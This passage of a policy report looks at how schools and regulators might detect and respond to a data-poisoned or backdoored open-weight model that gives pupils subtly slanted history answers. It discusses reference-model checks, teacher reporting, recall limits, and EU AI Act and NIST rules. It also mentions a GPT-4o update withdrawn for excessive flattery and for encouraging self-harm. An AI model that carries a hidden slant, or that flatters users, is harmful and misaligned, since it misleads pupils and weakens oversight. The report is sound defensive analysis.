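A second model can check the first as it writes. Kim and colleagues describe an existing method, CleanGen, that uses a reference model to replace suspicious tokens. This requires extra computation for every answer, and it works best on payloads that depend on particular words, whereas a slanted answer about history may contain no word that a fair model would avoid.

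The company could also compare the tutor's full answers with those of models from unrelated developers, both before release and while the tutor is in use. A person would still need to judge any disagreement, because historians also disagree with each other.

Models that look unrelated can share a backdoor, because two developers may have collected the same poisoned web pages, or two products with different names may have the same base model. Published results on reference models mostly concern conspicuous payloads, so they give no error rate for political slant.

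### Reports from teachers and pupils

Teachers who notice a slant need somewhere to report it. If only one in 10,000 of the history tutor's 17,000 slanted answers a day led to a report, the company would receive one or two reports a day. A school with 1,000 pupils would send one report about every three school years.

No single school would see a pattern, so the reports need to go to someone who can combine them. Each should include the question, the full answer, the date and the model version. Staff can then ask the bare model the same question to find out whether the fault is in the weights.

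The possible responses depend on who controls the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside evaluation found it excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the existing copies.

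The tutoring company could still replace the model in its own product. Other companies using the same base model might never hear about the problem unless somebody keeps a list of the products that depend on that model. Matsuoka also warns that replacing the model does not clean a contaminated memory or document store, and that restoring a backup can bring the problem back.

### What the rules require

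Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. It does not specify a test or an acceptable error rate. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it by up to 16 months.

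In education, the high-risk category covers systems that decide on admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive or watch for cheating in tests. It would probably include a tutor that marks essays or uses pupils' results to steer their learning, but probably not one that only answers history questions, even though slanted answers from that tutor could reach just as many pupils.

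The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to give technical information to companies that build on their models. Open-source models are exempt from the second requirement unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The tutoring company may therefore have no right to detailed documentation of the open-weight model it downloaded. The public summary would be far too general to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

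The Act's ban on deceptive AI is another possible route. By Starace and colleagues' summary, it covers deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm, but exempts research and development. A lawyer might struggle to show that a small change in pupils' opinions about a war is significant harm.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which Matsuoka uses for terminology, includes data and model poisoning. In its 2024 advice on secure development for generative AI, NIST recommends checking the origin and integrity of training data and protecting the weights. Buyers can use this guidance to decide what to ask a developer, but a developer could follow all of it and still miss a backdoor.

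School purchasing standards tend to focus on risks more familiar than backdoors. In England, the Department for Education's safety standards for generative AI products cover harmful content, monitoring, security and personal data. A tutoring company could probably meet most of them without knowing how its base model was trained. Schools can ask for more in a contract, such as the exact name and version of the base model, notice before it changes, a signed file, a place to report slanted answers and the right to stop using the product.

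### Who could afford the checks

Few schools could carry out any of this. A school that rents a model has no access to its weights and nobody who could interpret them. Reviewing 1,000 answers a day would take four or five full-time staff. Even the contract terms are of limited use if the school can't tell whether the supplier has met them.

The work costs each school less when many schools share it. Five reviewers would be a small expense for a service with a million pupils. A national education ministry could test a tutor once for every school that uses it. Teachers would contribute their subject knowledge and would not need to understand backdoors.

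The drawback of shared testing is that if a ministry approves one tutor and every school adopts it, a slant the ministry misses will reach all their pupils. Approving several tutors built on unrelated base models would limit how many pupils one slant reaches and let the ministry compare the tutors' answers, but it would have to pay for testing each one.
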